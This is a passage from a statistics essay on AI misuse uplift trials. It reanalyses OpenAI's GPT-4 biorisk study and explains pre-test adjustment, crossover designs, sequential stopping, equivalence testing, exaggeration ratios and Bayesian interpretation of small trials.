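Average scores favoured GPT-4 in nine of the ten comparisons across both cohorts, so a statistician whom Marcus consulted expected a combined test to be "massively significant". If all ten comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least nine in GPT-4's favour about 1% of the time. If the comparisons within each cohort had a correlation of 0.3, this would happen about 5% of the time. The consistent results are evidence of an effect, but much weaker evidence than ten independent comparisons would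 provide.

Marcus's most alarming figure came from one task, on which 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with 1 of 25 without it. He offered "four times more likely" as one possible reading and called for a larger follow-up. Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17, and an approximate 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33. Marcus had picked this task out of five because its ratio was striking, and corrections for multiple comparisons are meant to account for that kind of selection.

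He also concluded that experts were the group to worry about, since few students reached the threshold. The trial cannot establish that experts gained more than students. The difference between the two groups' accuracy gains is 0.63 points, and its standard error is about 0.53 under the assumptions above, so chance could easily explain it. Even a clear difference might have arisen because the experts used a less restricted model.

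### Choosing the summary afterwards

The obvious reply to Marcus is that total accuracy became the key test only after the results were known. Someone looking for an effect could also have tried total completeness, the number of high scores, the two cohorts combined or a different statistical test. Choosing the most favourable result is multiple testing too, even if only one p-value is published. An earlier draft of the FDA guidance, quoted by the regulatory affairs society RAPS, warns that analyses chosen after a trial has failed on its planned outcomes "do not yield definitive results", because a desire for success can influence the choice.

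How damaging this is depends on how many other summaries were serious candidates. With the assumed figures, a Bonferroni correction for two cohorts raises the experts' p-value from 0.012 to 0.023. Correcting for accuracy and completeness in both cohorts raises it to 0.046, still just under 0.05, and correcting for all five measures in both cohorts raises it to 0.12.

The shorter lists seem more reasonable. OpenAI defined a perfect accuracy score as successful completion of the task, and it listed accuracy first among its measures. Hardly anyone would have based a claim of uplift on how difficult people said the tasks were. Total accuracy was the natural choice even without a plan, so the result should count as moderately strong evidence that the research version of GPT-4 helped experts find correct information. It is weaker evidence than the same p-value from a test chosen in advance, because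 nobody can know what OpenAI's critics would have emphasised if the trial had found no effect on accuracy and a large effect on completeness.

OpenAI wrote that access to the research version may increase experts' ability to find such information, and that the sample was large enough to detect only very large effects. Its summary nevertheless described "at most a mild uplift". A non-significant result does not rule out a larger effect, so it cannot support "at most". With the assumed figures, the 95% confidence interval for the experts' average gain runs from about 0.1 to 1.6 points.

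### Testing in a fixed order

Researchers who care about several outcomes can rank their tests in advance and run each at the full 5% level, stopping at the first result that is not significant. This fixed-sequence method lets them run more than one test without correcting for 50. They don't need to divide α because the first false positive can only come from the first test in the order where there is no real effect, and that test has at most a 5% chance of being significant.

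OpenAI could have tested the experts' average accuracy first, then the students' average accuracy, and then completeness in each cohort. With the assumed figures, the experts' result would pass and the students' would fail, ending formal testing. If the students' accuracy had come first, testing would have ended immediately, and the experts' gain would have counted only as a lead for future work. The order should therefore reflect both how much each outcome matters and how likely the trial is to detect an effect on it.

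Drug trials use a broader version of the same idea, dividing outcomes into primary, secondary and exploratory ones. The primary and secondary outcomes share a plan for controlling false positives. Exploratory outcomes usually need no correction because, according to an FDA summary of the guidance, they do not support definitive conclusions. OpenAI could have classed the five tasks, the innovation scores and the difficulty ratings as exploratory. The researchers would still have published every result, but the main result would not have had to meet a stricter significance threshold because of the others.

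Later work has adopted parts of this approach. *LLM Novice Uplift* combined eight sets of tasks into one estimate of uplift with an interval, and kept the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for its many measures of how people wrote. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on teams using generative AI, specified Benjamini–Hochberg in advance. It reported the uncorrected p-values alongside the results of that correction and two stricter ones, so readers can see whether the choice of correction matters.

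### What one registered outcome would have settled

Suppose OpenAI had registered only one primary outcome, the experts' average accuracy over the five tasks, with a one-sided 5% test. There would have been no argument over the correction. If its footnote refers to the experts, the main result would also have been significant, and the headline could hardly have been that the finding was inconclusive.

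Pooling both cohorts would have doubled the sample but lowered the average gain to about 0.57 points. If the true gains equalled the observed ones, power would have been about 69%, compared with 76% for the experts alone. The pooled result would also have mixed two models and two kinds of user, a combination that was not relevant to any decision OpenAI had to make.

Registration would not have reduced the uncertainty about the size of the danger. A significant gain of 0.88 points would still have been a gain only in written answers, produced over a few hours by people who could not use the model's browsing or data-analysis tools and did not have to build anything. It also would not have shown whether the standard version, which refused some requests, helped experts at all.

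It might have changed how others reported the study, though. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence, lists it in a table as "No statistically significant uplift", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still summarises it as at most a mild and non-significant gain. Neither description is false, but someone who reads only these summaries will not learn that the result depended on a correction. Walsh mentioned the dispute in March 2024, but wrote that "the results" would have been significant without the correction, a broader claim than OpenAI's footnote, which covered only total accuracy.

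In its next study, reported in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI fixed one weakness of the design. It randomly assigned both experts and novices to the internet, the standard GPT-4o or a research version without refusals, so measuring the effect of the safeguards no longer depended on comparing cohorts. But comparing each of the two AI arms with the internet, in two cohorts and at five stages, gives 20 comparisons. The card shows the pass rates in a chart and names no primary outcome, so readers again have to decide which differences to count.

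## Getting more power from the same number of experts

Researchers who cannot recruit more experts can still make a more precise comparison with the ones they have. Much of the noise in a small trial comes from differences between people, and a good design removes part of it. Researchers can also compare several AI models against the same control group, or stop the trial as soon as the answer is clear. All these methods have limits, and some fail when people can learn from the treatment.

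### Adjusting for a pre-test

In a pre-test, every participant does a short task without AI before the random assignment. The researchers then fit a regression, known as analysis of covariance:

score = a + b × AI + c × pre-test + error

Here AI is 1 in the AI arm and 0 in the control arm, so b is the adjusted effect of AI. The coefficient c is the expected difference in final score for each one-point difference on the pre-test. If c is 0.7 and the AI arm happened to average 4 points higher on the pre-test, the regression subtracts 2.8 points from the AI arm's average final score minus the control arm's.

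Adjusting for a pre-test that has a correlation of ρ with the final score multiplies the required sample by 1 − ρ². Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007), in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance*, checked this rule with simulations and found it accurate for small trials once they added one person per arm. With a ρ of 0.7, the planned arthritis trial in their example needed 64 patients instead of 126. In the example with a 10-point gain and a standard deviation of 20, the same correlation cuts the sample from 50 people per arm to about 27. If the main task takes eight hours and the pre-test two, total expert time falls from 800 hours to 540.

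With a fixed number of experts, adjusting for a pre-test raises power. *A Rule of Thumb for the Power Gain due to Covariate Adjustment* (2023) estimates that if power is 80% without adjustment, adjustment multiplies it by about 1 + ρ²/2, where ρ is the correlation between the pre-test and the outcome. A ρ of 0.5 therefore raises power to 90%. The rule overstates the gain for very good pre-tests. At a ρ of 0.7 it gives nearly 100%, while a direct calculation gives 97.5%.

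Subtracting the pre-test from the final score is a poor substitute for the regression. Borm and colleagues show that it multiplies the required sample size by 2 − 2ρ, which saves no participants at ρ = 0.5 and requires 40% more at ρ = 0.3.

Years of experience are easier to collect than pre-test scores but usually less useful. People who all qualify as experts may differ by decades in experience and still be equally good at the task, or equally new to it. If experience has a correlation of 0.2 with the final score, adjusting for it reduces the required sample size by only 4%. A pre-test that resembles the main task measures current skill, along with motivation and familiarity with the format.

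Noisy grading limits the benefit of adjusting for a pre-test. Suppose true skill on the pre-test and true skill on the main task have a correlation of 0.9. If both scores have a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.54 and adjustment reduces the required sample by 29%. If both have a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlation is 0.72 and the reduction is 52%.

A trial can also have less power than planned if AI changes who does well. Suppose the pre-test has a correlation of 0.7 with the final score among controls, but only 0.3 in the AI arm, because AI helps weaker participants most. If the spread of scores is the same in both arms, the reduction in required sample size depends on the average correlation, 0.5. A trial planned with 27 people per arm would then have about 67% power instead of 80%.

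*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* tells researchers to collect baseline measures before assignment, because people who already know they will work without AI may try less hard on the pre-test. Researchers should also specify in advance which measures they will adjust for, since trying several and keeping the most favourable result is another form of multiple testing.

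Adjustment also reduces the sample needed when the outcome is success or failure. *Managing the resource demands of a large sample size in clinical trials* reports that adjusting for one yes-or-no characteristic reduced the sample size by 3% to 46%, depending on how strongly the characteristic predicted the outcome. The 46% reduction required a characteristic that multiplied the odds of success by 30.

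The adjusted odds ratio can be larger than the odds ratio calculated from overall success rates. Suppose half the participants are strong and half weak, with success rates of 80% and 20% without AI, and AI multiplies everyone's odds by 4. The rates rise to 94% and 50%, so overall success goes from 50% to 72%, an odds ratio of 2.6. Researchers can avoid confusion by using the fitted model to report overall success rates with and without AI.

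### Stratified and matched assignment

Researchers can also use the pre-test to balance the arms from the start. In stratified assignment, they group people by score and randomly split each group evenly between the arms. If ten of 20 participants are strong, each of the two arms gets five of them. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends this method for trials with fewer than 500 participants, and some of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested stratifying by prior AI experience.

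Balancing the groups on pre-test scores matters most in very small trials. Regression corrects for chance imbalance, but the correction is imprecise. On average, the imbalance increases the variance of the adjusted effect by 12.5% with 12 people and by about 1% with 100. Good balance avoids most of this increase.

Stratification fails to balance the arms when it creates too many groups. Dividing 12 people by three yes-or-no characteristics makes eight groups, several with only one person or none. *Designing and conducting proof-of-concept chronic pain analgesic clinical trials* therefore recommends stratifying on only a few variables strongly linked to the outcome. For 12 experts, stratifying on one pre-test score is enough.

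In a matched-pair design, researchers rank participants by pre-test score, pair those with adjacent scores, and flip a coin to decide which member of each pair gets AI. Everyone must take the pre-test before anyone starts, so matching does not suit trials that enrol people one at a time.

If researchers analyse differences within pairs and one person leaves, the partner's result is lost too. With four pairs, the coin flips have only 16 possible outcomes, so a one-sided test based on those flips cannot give a p-value below 6.25%. Adjusting for the pre-test score instead keeps most of the benefit of pairing and lets researchers use the remaining partner's result. Researchers who leave the stratification variable out of the analysis usually overestimate the noise and lose power, which is one reason Borm and colleagues recommend including it.

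### Each expert with and without AI

In a crossover trial, everyone works in both conditions, and chance decides the order. Each expert then serves as their own control, so stable differences in skill cancel out. Lakens (2016), in *Why Within-Subject Designs Require Fewer Participants than Between-Subject Designs*, gives the total number of people as

N crossover = N parallel × (1 − ρ) / 2

where ρ is the correlation between a person's two scores. The division by 2 reflects the two results that each person supplies, and the factor 1 − ρ reflects the skill that both results share. With a ρ of 0.5, a crossover needs a quarter as many people as a trial with separate arms, about 25 instead of 100 in the running example. Each person does twice the work, so the saving in expert hours is a half.

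The crossover design comes from medicine. In *CONSORT 2010 statement*, a reporting checklist extended to crossover trials, Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019) call the design most appropriate for stable conditions and for treatments with reversible, short-lived effects, and inappropriate when a treatment can cure the condition. An expert who has solved a task is like a cured patient, because they cannot attempt the task afresh.

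Practice and fatigue change scores from one session to the next, but they affect both conditions equally if equal numbers of people start in each. This balancing does not remove carry-over, which is an effect of the first condition that persists into the second.

Suppose people average 50 without AI, AI adds 10 points, and practice adds 5 in the second session. People who start with AI also learn something that adds 6 points when they later work without it. They score 60 with AI and then 61 without. Those who start without AI score 50 and then 65 with it. The averages are 62.5 with AI and 55.5 without, so the measured effect is 7 points instead of 10. Practice cancels out, but carry-over lowers the measured effect by 3 points, half its size, and the trial needs about twice as many people to detect the smaller difference. Carry-over can also exaggerate uplift, for example if people who have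 relied on a chatbot make less effort when they lose it.

In crossover trials, drug researchers leave a gap between treatments so that the first drug can leave the body. Two weeks were enough in one trial that Dwan and colleagues quote. But someone who learns from a model which database to search, or how to break a problem into steps, will still know it two weeks later. Few expert tasks fully meet the requirement in *Experimental designs for small randomised clinical trials* (Cornu, Kassai and colleagues, 2013) that the outcome in a crossover trial must not be sensitive to learning.

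A statistical test for carry-over won't solve the problem. With 26 people in the example, the standard error is about 4 points for the estimated effect of AI but nearly 14 for the estimated carry-over, which relies on comparing different people. The test would be very unlikely to detect a carry-over of 6 points. Dwan and colleagues also warn against testing for carry-over and dropping the second session if the test is significant, because this approach gives biased results.

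Researchers can reduce carry-over by giving each person a different task in each session. *A Comparative Study on Reward Models for UI Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an experiment on adaptive software, chose a crossover because of small samples and planned a different application for each session. The tasks must be similar enough to draw on the same skill, but different enough that solving one does not reveal the answer to the next. People may still carry general methods from one task to the next. If that seems likely, it is safer to have everyone do the first task without AI and randomise AI access only for the second. The first task then serves as a pre-test, and nobody works without AI after using it.

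### Twelve experts and four tasks each

Suppose 12 experts can each do four tasks, A to D, which a pilot has shown to be about equally hard. Each expert does two tasks with AI and two without. There are six possible pairs of AI tasks (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD), and the researchers randomly assign two experts to each. Six experts therefore do each task with AI and six without it, so any remaining differences in difficulty cancel out.

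One expert in each pair does the tasks in a random order, and the other does them in the reverse order. If one expert uses AI on the first and third tasks they do, the other uses it on their second and fourth. Steady improvement or tiredness then affects both conditions equally.

The table compares this plan with other uses of the same 12 people. It assumes a 10-point gain for everyone, a standard deviation of 20 on each task, a correlation of 0.5 between any two tasks, no carry-over and a one-sided 5% test.

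| Design | Power |
|---|---|
| Six per arm, one task each | 20% |
| Six per arm, four tasks each | 27% |
| One task as a pre-test, then three tasks with six matched people per arm | 34% |
| Every expert does two tasks with AI and two without | 77% |

A trial with separate arms and one task per person would need about 92 experts to match the last row. Giving each expert more tasks adds little power on its own when the arms contain different people, because six experts who happen to be strong remain strong on every task.

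Power falls from 77% to a little under 60% if the benefit of AI varies between experts with a standard deviation of 10 points. Carry-over is a bigger problem than in a two-session trial, because two thirds of the tasks done without AI now come after at least one task done with it. If using AI once adds 6 points to all later work without it, the measured gain shrinks to 6 points and power falls to about 42%. The design therefore suits short, varied tasks, such as the separate bugs and features in METR's developer trial, better than long tasks that share a method.

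### Sharing one control arm

Researchers testing several AI models can compare each one with the same control arm. If all arms are the same size, testing four models takes five arms instead of the eight that four separate trials would need.

Because every comparison uses the controls, the control arm should be larger than the others. If each of k AI arms has n people and the control arm has n₀, the variance of each comparison is σ²(1/n + 1/n₀). For a fixed total, this is smallest when

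n₀ = n√k

With four models and 120 people, the shared control group would have 40 people and each model would have 20. Four separate trials of the same precision would need about 213 people. Most of the saving comes from sharing the control group, since with five equal groups of 24, the variance of each comparison with the controls would be only 11% higher. Equal groups are better if the researchers mainly want to compare the models with each other.

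Chance error in the control arm also affects every comparison. If the controls happen to be weak, all four models look better than they are, and a reader may mistake four positive results for four independent confirmations.

### Controls from an earlier study

Reusing the controls from an earlier study appears to reduce recruitment even further. Hong and colleagues found that five of 76 novices completed the core laboratory tasks without AI, so a team testing a 2026 model might consider using that result as its control and recruiting only an AI arm.

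Nobody randomly assigned people between the two studies, so any change since the first one would look like an effect of AI. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that even six months later, the same people would be more familiar with language models and perform differently. Recruitment, graders and instructions may also have changed. Search engines increasingly include AI, so "internet only" controls from 2023 and 2026 may have used quite different tools.

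Suppose the new participants would have scored 5 points higher than the old controls even without AI. With a standard deviation of 20 and 50 people in each group, an AI system with no effect would pass a one-sided 5% test 35% of the time. Recruiting more people would raise that figure, as it does with biased grading.

Old controls can still supplement a new control arm if the analysis gives them less weight. If the true control average varies between studies with a standard deviation of 5 points, 50 old controls provide about as much information as 12 new ones. Even an unlimited number of old controls would provide no more information than 16 new ones. This standard deviation is a guess unless several earlier studies exist, so researchers should show how the result changes under different assumed values.

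### Stopping early

A trial can use fewer people if the researchers check the results partway through and stop when the effect is clear. They have to plan these checks because each extra test raises the chance of a false positive. If AI has no effect and researchers test at the usual two-sided 5% level halfway through and again at the end, the chance of a false positive is about 8%. With five equally spaced tests it is about 14%, and with ten about 19%.

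Group-sequential designs use a stricter threshold at each look to keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. The table shows two standard rules for a trial with two looks at the data, designed to detect an effect of d = 0.5 with 80% power. Pocock's rule uses the same threshold at both looks, while the O'Brien–Fleming rule sets a much stricter threshold at the first look than at the second.

| Rule | p-value needed halfway | p-value needed at the end | Maximum per arm | Average per arm if d = 0.5 | Average per arm if AI has no effect |
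|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | – | 0.05 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Pocock | 0.029 | 0.029 | 70 | 54 | 69 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.005 | 0.048 | 64 | 57 | 64 |

Under Pocock's rule, the researchers test after 35 people per arm. They have a 47% chance of stopping there if the true d is 0.5, and an 88% chance if it is 0.8. But they must be able to recruit 70 per arm, seven more than in an ordinary trial, and will probably need all of them if AI has no effect. The O'Brien–Fleming rule is usually safer for a team with a fixed supply of experts, because it requires at most one more person per arm than an ordinary trial.

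Trials that stop early tend to exaggerate the effect, because they stop when the results look unusually good. With Pocock's rule and a true d of 0.5, the average estimated d is about 0.70 in trials that stop halfway.

Researchers can also stop a trial early when success looks unlikely. Suppose they add a rule to the O'Brien–Fleming plan that ends the trial if the AI arm is not ahead at the halfway point. If AI has no effect, the average sample falls from 64 to about 48 per arm. If the true d is 0.5, the rule lowers power by at most about two percentage points. In a misuse study, though, the confidence interval after 32 people per arm is wide, so stopping there may leave too little evidence to call a model safe.

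Bayesian designs often stop when the probability that AI helps passes a set level, such as 97.5%. Researchers can update this probability after every result, but repeated checks still produce more false positives. With a prior that favours no particular effect, a 97.5% threshold is almost the same as a two-sided 5% test for improvement, so checking it repeatedly raises the false-positive rate just as repeating the test would. Designers should therefore simulate the whole stopping rule, assuming AI has no effect, before using it. They could also stop when the credible interval is narrow enough, whichever arm is ahead.

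Partway through a trial, a statistician can re-estimate the standard deviation and the correlation with the pre-test, without comparing the arms or knowing who had AI, and then adjust the sample size. This suits uplift trials well because pilots with experts rarely give reliable values for either quantity. *Blinded sample size recalculation in randomized controlled trials with analysis of covariance* (Kanata, Hagiwara and Oba, 2025) examines this approach for trials that adjust for baseline measures.

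An early look at the results saves nothing if all participants work at the same time, as in the laboratory trial's eight-week summer programme. The design requires participants to start in batches and graders to finish one batch before the next begins.

### Choosing a method

The savings do not simply add up. For example, a crossover already removes stable differences in skill, so a pre-test adds little to it. The table gives the reduction in participants compared with an ordinary two-arm trial, unless it states another comparison.

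| Method | Typical saving | Main assumption | When to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for a pre-test | 25% at ρ = 0.5, 49% at ρ = 0.7 | The pre-test predicts scores both with and without AI | The pre-test would teach people the main task |
| Stratified or matched assignment | With adjustment already planned, up to 11% more with 12 people and 1% with 100 | The balancing measure predicts the outcome | There are more groups than the sample can fill |
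| Each expert in both conditions | 75% at ρ = 0.5 | Experience with AI does not change later work without it | There is one long task, or AI teaches reusable methods |
| One control arm for several models | 27% for two models and 44% for four, compared with separate trials | All arms run at the same time with similar people | The main question is which model is best |
| Controls from an earlier study | Up to 50% | Nothing relevant has changed except the AI system | They would be the only controls |
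| Two planned looks | 10–15% on average if the effect is as large as planned | Results arrive before the next batch starts | Everyone works at the same time |

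## Reading significant and non-significant results

Small trials usually produce wide confidence intervals, but readers often remember only whether the result was significant. This can mislead them, because the true effect may be large even when the result is non-significant, and the estimated effect is probably too large when the result is significant.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

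Suppose two trials use the 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20, and a gain of 10 points would matter. The observed gain is 3 points in both. The trial with 25 people per arm has a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to 14 points and a two-sided p-value of 0.60. The trial with 200 per arm has an interval from about −1 to 7 points and a p-value of 0.13. Neither result is significant, but only the larger trial gives good evidence that the gain is below 10 points. A higher p-value therefore does not show that a model is safer, since the larger trial has the lower p-value.

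Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) write in *Beyond “non-significant” results* that interpreting a non-significant result as "no effect" is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. They point out that such a result can mean that no meaningful difference exists, or that the sample was too small or too variable to reveal one.

In the laboratory trial of 153 novices, the restricted mean time for the preparatory pipetting task was 11.3 days with AI and 14.5 days without it (P = 0.36). The interval for the difference runs from 10.2 days sooner to 3.7 days later, so AI could have cut the average by 70% or raised it by 25%. Hong and colleagues also tested whether the effect of AI depended on participants' non-verbal reasoning. The estimated ratio of odds ratios was 0.94, where 1 means no dependence (P = 0.90). The interval runs from 0.39 to 2.27, so despite the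 high p-value, good reasoners could have benefited much less than others or much more.

### Showing that uplift is below a limit

In an ordinary test, researchers assume there is no effect and check whether the data contradict that assumption. To show that uplift is small, they have to assume instead that it is at least as large as some limit, and check whether the data contradict that. The limit should be the smallest effect that matters, and researchers must set it before they see the results.

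With a 5% significance level, the rule is

estimate + 1.645 × standard error < limit

In the example, the upper bound is 12.3 points for the trial with 25 per arm and 6.3 points for the trial with 200 per arm. If the limit is 10 points, only the larger trial's upper bound is below it.

This is the same calculation as a non-inferiority test in medicine, which shows that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a set margin. Here the researchers show that people without AI are not worse than people with it by more than the limit. An equivalence test adds a lower limit, so it also rules out large harm. It usually consists of two one-sided tests, and both must be significant. At the 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two limits.

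In *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, Lakens gives an example of researchers who want to show that a tiring task did not affect people's mood. With 15 people per group, the difference was −0.32 points on a rating scale, and the 90% interval ran from −0.99 to 0.35. If a difference of half a point would matter, this result is inconclusive. With 200 people per group and the same averages, the interval would run from about −0.50 to −0.14, just inside the half-point limit. The difference would then be statistically significant but too small to matter.

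An uplift trial can therefore have more than two possible results. The table assumes that only gains of 10 points or more matter.

| 90% interval for the gain | Reading |
|---|---|
| −6 to 12 | Inconclusive |
| −4 to 7 | Any uplift is below the limit |
| 2 to 8 | AI helps, but by less than the limit |
| 3 to 18 | AI helps, perhaps by more than the limit |
| 12 to 24 | AI helps by more than the limit |

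Isager and Fitzgerald (2024) describe a formal version of this approach, three-sided testing, which checks simultaneously whether an effect lies below, within or above the range of effects too small to matter. They report that it neither raises error rates nor reduces power compared with the standard equivalence test.

Proving that uplift is small can take more people than detecting it. If d is the true effect and Δ the limit, both in standard deviations, then

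n per arm = 2(zα + zβ)² / (Δ − d)²

To have 80% power to show that uplift is below half a standard deviation (d = 0.5), a trial needs about 50 people per arm if AI has no effect, and about 137 if the true d is 0.2. With 25 per arm, the observed d would have to be below about 0.03 to show this. Most misuse trials are too small to show it unless the AI arm happens to do no better than the controls.

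Hoenig and Heisey (2001) note in *The Abuse of Power* that the choice of starting assumption determines who bears the burden of proof. They argue that in public health and regulation it is often more important to avoid wrongly concluding that there is no difference, much as OpenAI argued about evaluations of model risk. A developer that runs a tiny trial will probably find nothing significant under an ordinary test and can present that as reassurance, but the same trial will probably fail if the developer has to show that uplift is below a limit.

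But this protects only against imprecision. Suppose the true uplift is 12 points, the limit is 10, and non-use and contamination together shrink the measured effect by 30%, to 8.4 points. A trial with 200 people per arm would then have about a 20% chance of wrongly showing that uplift is below the limit, compared with less than 1% if everyone had followed the rules. The measured effect would also shrink if the model refused requests or participants used it badly. Before accepting that uplift is below the limit, readers should check that the trial gave AI a fair chance to help.

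Whether the limit is absolute or relative also matters. The laboratory trial's end-to-end result would have met a limit of 10 percentage points but not a limit of a doubled success rate, and nobody had set either limit in advance.

### When nobody succeeds

If no one in the AI arm completes a task, the estimated success rate is zero and the usual formula for the standard error also gives zero. The true rate is still uncertain. If it is p, the chance that all n people fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance equals 5%:

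upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| People, none successful | Upper 95% bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A quick approximation is 3/n, which gives 12% for 25 people.

In the earlier risk model, 200 people a year attempt a harmful task, and ten extra successes would justify stronger safeguards. If none of 25 people in a trial succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 11.3%, or about 23 successes a year. Ruling out a rate of 5%, or ten successes a year, would take 59 people with no successes. In RAND's exercise, none of the 11 teams with a model wrote a plan in the satisfactory range, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 24% for such teams.

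These bounds apply only to people like the volunteers, and more capable or more patient attackers could succeed more often.

### Why significant effects are exaggerated

In a trial with 25 people per arm, the standard error of d is 0.28, so an estimate is significant in a two-sided 5% test only if it is above about 0.55 or below −0.55. If the true d is 0.3, the trial has about 18% power, and every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 1.8 times the true effect. On average, significant estimates are about 2.4 times the true effect.

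Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call this a Type M error, for magnitude, and measure it by the exaggeration ratio. A Type S error, for sign, is a significant result in the wrong direction. To calculate both, researchers choose a plausible true effect from evidence outside the trial and take the standard error from the trial itself. They then work out what the significant results would look like if they repeated the trial many times. The table does this for 25 people per arm, using the normal approximation.

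| True d | Power | Average size of a significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 0.67 | 6.7 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 0.71 | 2.4 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 0.76 | 1.5 | 0.02% |
| 0.8 | 81% | 0.90 | 1.1 | almost none |

An eightfold difference in the true effect changes the average significant estimate by only about a third. A reader can therefore infer little about how much AI really helps from a significant d of 0.7 in a trial of this size. Significant results with the wrong sign are a serious problem only when power is very low. In a one-sided test for uplift, they can occur only if AI makes people perform worse.

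Gelman and Carlin apply their method to a study that found a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle. Because election polls had moved so little, Gelman and Carlin considered a true difference of 2 points at the upper end of what was plausible. With its standard error of 8.1 points, the study would have 6% power to detect a difference that size. A significant result would have the wrong sign 24% of the time and exaggerate the difference almost tenfold on average.

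They also reject the idea that a significant result is more impressive because it came from a small study, where only a strong effect should be visible through the noise. A weak effect can also reach significance with enough luck, and that luck then inflates the published estimate.

A sceptic could misuse this method, because almost any unwelcome finding looks unreliable if the assumed true effect is small enough. Gelman and Carlin recommend trying a range of effects and justifying them with outside evidence, but there may be very little evidence about a new AI model. The exaggeration ratio is also an average, so it can't be used to correct a single estimate. If the true d is 0.3 and the ratio is 2.4, dividing by the ratio turns an estimate of 0.56 into 0.23 and an estimate of 1.2 into 0.5, neither of which matches the true effect.

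Gelman (2016) wrote in a blog post, *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, that he would not typically use these tools himself because he does not want to summarise results by statistical significance at all. The exaggeration comes from selecting results by significance. If researchers publish every trial, whatever its result, the estimates are right on average.

Selecting non-significant results, by contrast, biases the estimated effect downward. With 25 people per arm and a true d of 0.3, the non-significant estimates average about 0.21. If developers were more willing to publish reassuring trials than alarming ones, the published evidence would understate uplift.

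### What low power has done to other fields

In 2013, Button and co-authors examined neuroscience studies covered by 49 meta-analyses. Treating each meta-analysis's estimate as the true effect, they found that the studies had a median power of 21%. They concluded that many of the field's significant findings were probably false.

Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017), in *Power-up*, reanalysed all 730 studies in those meta-analyses and found a similar median power, 23%, but power varied widely. The median was 11% for candidate-gene studies and 50% for psychology studies, and some studies had very high power. A field's median is therefore a poor guide to the power of any one study. The same is true of uplift trials, which differ at least as much in size and design.

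Low power makes false findings a larger share of the significant ones because it reduces the number of true ones. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* gives the formula

share of significant results that are true = power × R / (power × R + α)

where R is the number of real effects tested for every null one. Suppose a quarter of the models that researchers test give real uplift, so R is 1/3. With an α of 5%, about 84% of significant results are true if power is 80%, but only about 55% if power is 18%.

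In *Empirical assessment of published effect sizes and power*, Szucs and Ioannidis (2017) collected 26,841 statistical results from 3,801 papers in psychology and cognitive neuroscience. The median effect was 0.93 standard deviations among significant results and 0.24 among non-significant ones. Part of this gap reflects real differences in effect size, because larger effects are easier to detect, but selecting results by significance would produce a gap even if every true effect were the same size.

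### Power calculated after the trial

When a result is not significant, researchers sometimes calculate the power the trial would have had if the true effect equalled the observed one. This "observed power" adds nothing to the p-value. For a one-sided test based on a bell curve, Hoenig and Heisey show that

observed power = 1 − Φ(zα − zp)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value, and zp is the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero. With α at 5%, a p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of 50%, a p-value of 0.20 gives 21%, and a p-value of 0.50 gives 5%. Anyone who explains a p-value of 0.20 by saying that the trial had only 21% power has merely restated it.

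Among non-significant results, those with the highest observed power have the lowest p-values, and therefore the most evidence of an effect. Some researchers reverse this, arguing that a non-significant result supports "no effect" more strongly when observed power is high. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) defends some calculations based on observed effects but agrees that they are often uninformative for a single test. Greenland (2012) found that after-the-fact power was still common in internal reports, especially for litigation, where it may support claims that a study was adequate when it had too few people to reach any conclusion.

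Power is more useful when it is calculated for an effect size chosen independently of the result. With 25 people per arm, a trial will be non-significant about 81% of the time if the true d is 0.3, and 95% of the time if AI has no effect. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely should lower the probability of uplift only from 50% to 46% after a non-significant result. With 80% power, the probability would fall to 17%.

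Once the data are collected, a confidence interval is a better guide than power, because it also uses the size of the estimate. Hoenig and Heisey give an example with an estimate of 2 and a 95% interval from −0.01 to 4.01. The data do not rule out an effect of 4, because 4 is inside the interval, even though the test had 97% power to detect an effect that large and the result was not significant.

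### A Bayesian reading

A confidence interval does not give the probability that AI helps. To calculate that probability, researchers need a prior, which describes how likely they thought different effects were before the trial. They combine the prior with the data to get a posterior, which describes how likely those effects are after the trial.

If the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ, and the trial's estimate has standard error s, then

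posterior average = estimate × τ² / (τ² + s²)

The prior pulls the estimate towards zero, and the pull is stronger when the trial is small or the prior is narrow. If true effects vary as the prior assumes, the shrinkage corrects the exaggeration, even in trials that readers noticed only because they were significant.

Suppose a trial with 25 people per arm gives a d of 0.44 with a standard error of 0.28. This is about what the illustrative figures for OpenAI's experts imply for one task. The table shows four readings of this result. A flat prior treats all effect sizes as equally likely before the trial.

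| Prior | Posterior average | 95% credible interval | Chance that AI helps | Chance that d exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.44 | −0.11 to 0.99 | 94% | 42% |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.14 to 0.81 | 91% | 25% |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.47 | 82% | 2% |
| Centred on 0.5, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.16 to 0.80 | over 99% | 45% |

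AI is likely to help under all four priors. The probability that it helps by more than half a standard deviation varies with the prior, and the decision may depend on that probability.

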